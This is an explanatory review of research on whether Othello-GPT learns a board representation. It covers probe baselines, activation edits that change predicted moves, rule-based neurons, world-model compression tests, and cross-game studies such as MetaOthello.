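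Comparing functions of the input with functions of the activations can be unfair when one has many more numbers to work with than the other. For such cases, the three authors suggest replacing the network with a random function from the input to the activation space and checking whether the same kind of probe can still recover the description. An untrained Othello-GPT is one such function. If the probe fails, they write, this strongly suggests that the real network performs "a nontrivial transformation" on its input. That wording fits the 2022 control well because it implies that training changed the activations in an important way, but not that the result is a board.

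## Evidence from editing the network and tracing its rules

A probe can decode the board state from the network's activations even if the network never uses it to choose a move. The board state might be a by-product of some other computation, and the gap in probe accuracy between the trained and untrained networks would be the same. Better probes and baselines cannot settle whether the network uses the board state, because a probe only reads activations without changing them. Nanda and colleagues call probing "correlational, not causal" for this reason.

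A chess experiment gives some grounds for the worry. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and played legal moves against them, trying to provoke illegal replies. One strategy was to pick the move that made a board probe most wrong. This strategy should have worked well if the network relied on the board that the probe reads. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time, while random moves succeeded 67%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded boards have no causal role in most of their networks. However, their probes read only the last layer, and earlier layers might already have used the board.

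### Changing a disc inside the network

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues changed the board and checked whether the predicted moves changed with it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Give the network a partial game, then choose a tile and a new state for it, such as turning a white disc on E6 black. Call the changed board *B*′.
2. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the activation vector *x* for the latest move.
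3. Change *x* until the nonlinear probe reports the new state.
4. Put the changed vector back, let the network compute its next layer, and repeat the edit there and at every later layer.
5. Count the legal moves on *B*′, call that number *N*, and compare them with the network's *N* highest-scoring moves.

The third step reverses the way a probe learns. In training, the activations stay fixed and the probe's weights change to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answer is from the correct one. Here the weights stay fixed and the activations change:

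*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

*L* is the probe's loss when *B*′ counts as the correct board, ∂*L*/∂*x* measures how that loss changes with each of the 512 activations, and α sets the size of the step.

The fourth step is necessary because each layer also draws on the vectors for earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. It stayed flipped only after they repeated the edit at later layers. Starting at layer 4 worked best, because earlier layers don't represent the board reliably and a later start leaves the network too little computation to adapt its predictions.

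An error is either an illegal move among the network's top *N* predictions or a legal move missing from them. There are *N* legal moves, so each illegal move in the top *N* leaves out a legal one and counts as two errors. On 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, or about 60 wrong moves in total. The baseline, which scores the unedited network's predictions against the changed board, averaged 2.68 errors. On 1,000 positions that legal play cannot reach, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors, or about 30 wrong moves in total, and the baseline averaged 2.59.

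The unreachable positions are harder to explain by surface statistics, because no game in the training data could have led to them. They also count against the idea that the activations hold only a list of moves from which the probe computes the flips. If that were so, the edit would have had to change the stored moves, but no legal list of moves produces an unreachable board. This argument is not conclusive, because an edited vector need not correspond to any legal game.

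Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition. Their linear probe, trained on player-relative labels, has a direction in activation space for each state of each tile. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that tile at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *p* is the direction and α sets how far to push. Pushing along a fixed direction is much less likely to exploit the probe's quirks than gradient descent, which can find any change that produces the desired probe output.

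| Edit | Method | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Gradient | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Gradient | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit the board after move 30 | Addition | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | Subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

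Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, rebuilt the linear probes and also reports near-perfect edits.

The network may not rely only on its board representation to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty tiles are likely to be legal moves by then, so simpler cues might be enough. But edits to the board representation still worked on late positions, so the network still used it there.

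### Why the untrained network cannot be the baseline for edits

An untrained Othello-GPT picks an illegal move more than nine times out of ten, so it has no reliable legal predictions for an edit to redirect. Its probes also get a quarter of the tiles wrong, so there is no accurate board to change. Because an edit would be bound to fail on this network whatever the trained network does, the useful comparison is the trained network with and without the edit.

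A closer counterpart to the untrained control would be to push the trained network's activations equally far in a random direction, to check whether disturbance alone produces the result. It probably would not, because a random push might make the predictions worse but is unlikely to turn them into the legal moves of one particular altered board.

The edits show that later layers use the information the probe recovers, which the untrained control could not show. They also weaken Mitchell's objection that the probe might compute this information itself, because the probe determines the edit but the network's later layers must then produce the new moves.

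### A board built from many small rules

Successful edits don't show how the network computes its board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for this computation in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. They found a rule in the first two layers that shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is right when the new disc on A4 has captured B4 and C4 by trapping them against D4, but it can be wrong when the move captured discs along another line. When it is wrong, later layers correct the tiles.

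The researchers also studied how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each tile. In three of the later layers, they found neurons that detect 75.2% of these patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Disabling such neurons in the middle layers generally made the corresponding move less likely. Disabling them in the last layer made the move more likely, by 15% on average, so the neurons there lower the probabilities of legal moves. The researchers suggest that this helps to even out the probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games.

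Their best guess is that the network has learned "just a bag of independent heuristics", though they could not rule out a succinct algorithm alongside them. Commenters on the post questioned whether eight layers could do much better. The obvious algorithm replays the game move by move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps. A transformer cannot compute each board from the previous finished one, because a board is finished only in a late layer and the next calculation starts in an early one. Another commenter noted that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. The finding therefore bears on how elegant and general the computation is. It is compatible with the network having learned a board, since many of the rules update one.

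In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (November 2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs just flipped. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. Trees that used the board as read by probes did about as well as those that used the true one, as one would expect if the neurons respond to the network's own record of the board.

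They then disabled the neurons that their trees linked to a particular pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% when a different pattern made the same move legal. On the 48 tiles outside the central 4 by 4 block, the figures were 7.7% and 0.76%. The neurons do affect the moves that their rules describe, but the probability usually stayed above the 1% threshold, so other mechanisms must contribute. More than half of the neurons in that layer had no good short description. Like the 2024 post, this work assumes that the network has learned to represent the board and tries to explain how the network uses that representation.

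### Do different move lists lead to the same board?

A network could represent the board accurately at most positions and still treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for this without looking at activations. They count a move as accepted if the network gives it a probability above 1%.

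Their compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same board. The network generates 30 continuations after the first list, and the pair fails if the network rejects any move of those continuations after the second list. The distinction test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that are legal from one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also accepts from the first board and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network separates this way that are in fact legal from only the first board. They ran each test on 1,000 samples, using an untrained transformer and the networks that Li and colleagues had released.

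| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic network recognises almost perfectly when two openings lead to the same board. The championship network does no better at this than the untrained one, even though its best probe got only 9.4% of tiles wrong.

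The zero probably overstates the championship network's failure. The test boards came from random games, which look little like the human games the network was trained on. It also learned to predict moves that people choose, so it may give a legal but poor move less than 1% probability even if it has the rules right. Balogh and Jelasity criticise the 1% threshold as ad hoc. But a second test that does not use the threshold also found the championship network weaker. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games and sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks finished every game legally. With 10% of moves replaced, the synthetic network still finished 97% of games legally, and the championship network finished 5%.

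Their main experiment, on taxi routes in Manhattan, shows a limit of the untrained-network control. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions and, following Li and colleagues, used a randomly initialised network as a baseline. In a network trained on shortest routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, compared with 10% for the untrained network. Yet the trained network's compression precision was only 0.10, and when random detours replaced 10% of its turns, only 8% of its routes remained valid. A probe can do far better on a trained network than on an untrained one even if the trained network has no coherent map.

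For Othello, these results are evidence against a coherent world model in the championship network but for one in the synthetic network. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the synthetic network assigned to illegal moves rose over the game but reached only 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could also distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied tile, failing to outflank a disc, and moving out of turn. Cao and colleagues did not edit these representations, so their results don't show whether the network uses them.

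### Other language models and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard looked for evidence of a learned board without relying on probes. They cite the fall in probe error from 26.2% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one, but worry that probes can pick up spurious correlations and do not reveal how a network arranges its information overall. They trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. For seven pairs of these models, they learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's and measured how closely the mapped vectors matched the other model's in direction. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probing work.

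The study has no untrained comparison. Its "non-pretrained" models had no earlier training on language, but they were trained on Othello. Two networks that receive the same moves may have similar activations because they share an input, and the linear map can increase the resemblance. Untrained versions of the seven models would show how much similarity arises this way. The models used for the alignment had also seen only 20,000 games each and still chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games, so high similarity between them is weak evidence that they represent the board accurately. Yuan and Søgaard support the claim that models learn the board and argue that it holds across architectures, but their alignment scores are weaker evidence for it than the edits are.

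In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the game to test how general the earlier results were. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the labels of the tiles. They trained eight-layer networks on equal mixtures of two games, then repeated Nanda and colleagues' edits, using a probe trained on one game to change the network's representation of the board in the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with a probe trained on the same game, so the network used largely the same board representation for both games.

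With scrambled labels, the directions for the two games looked unrelated at first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03, where 1 means that two directions are identical. After the researchers rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity rose to 0.98. Shuffled probes fitted the same way reached 0.68. So fitting alone can produce substantial similarity, which is why the missing baseline in the seven-model study is a problem. The 0.68 can't serve as that baseline, because the two studies used different vectors and fitting methods.

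The networks still had to keep conflicting rules apart. For standard Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost discs, Chawla and colleagues traced this separation to a small group of components in the middle layers. They tested openings that are legal in both games and looked at next moves that are legal in only one. Of the probability the network gave these moves, a share of 0.48 went to those legal in standard Othello. Steering the components towards standard Othello raised this share to 0.68, and steering them towards the variant lowered it to 0.01. *MetaOthello* starts from the finding that the networks learn a board and extends it to related games, although every network had the same design and none learned more than two games.
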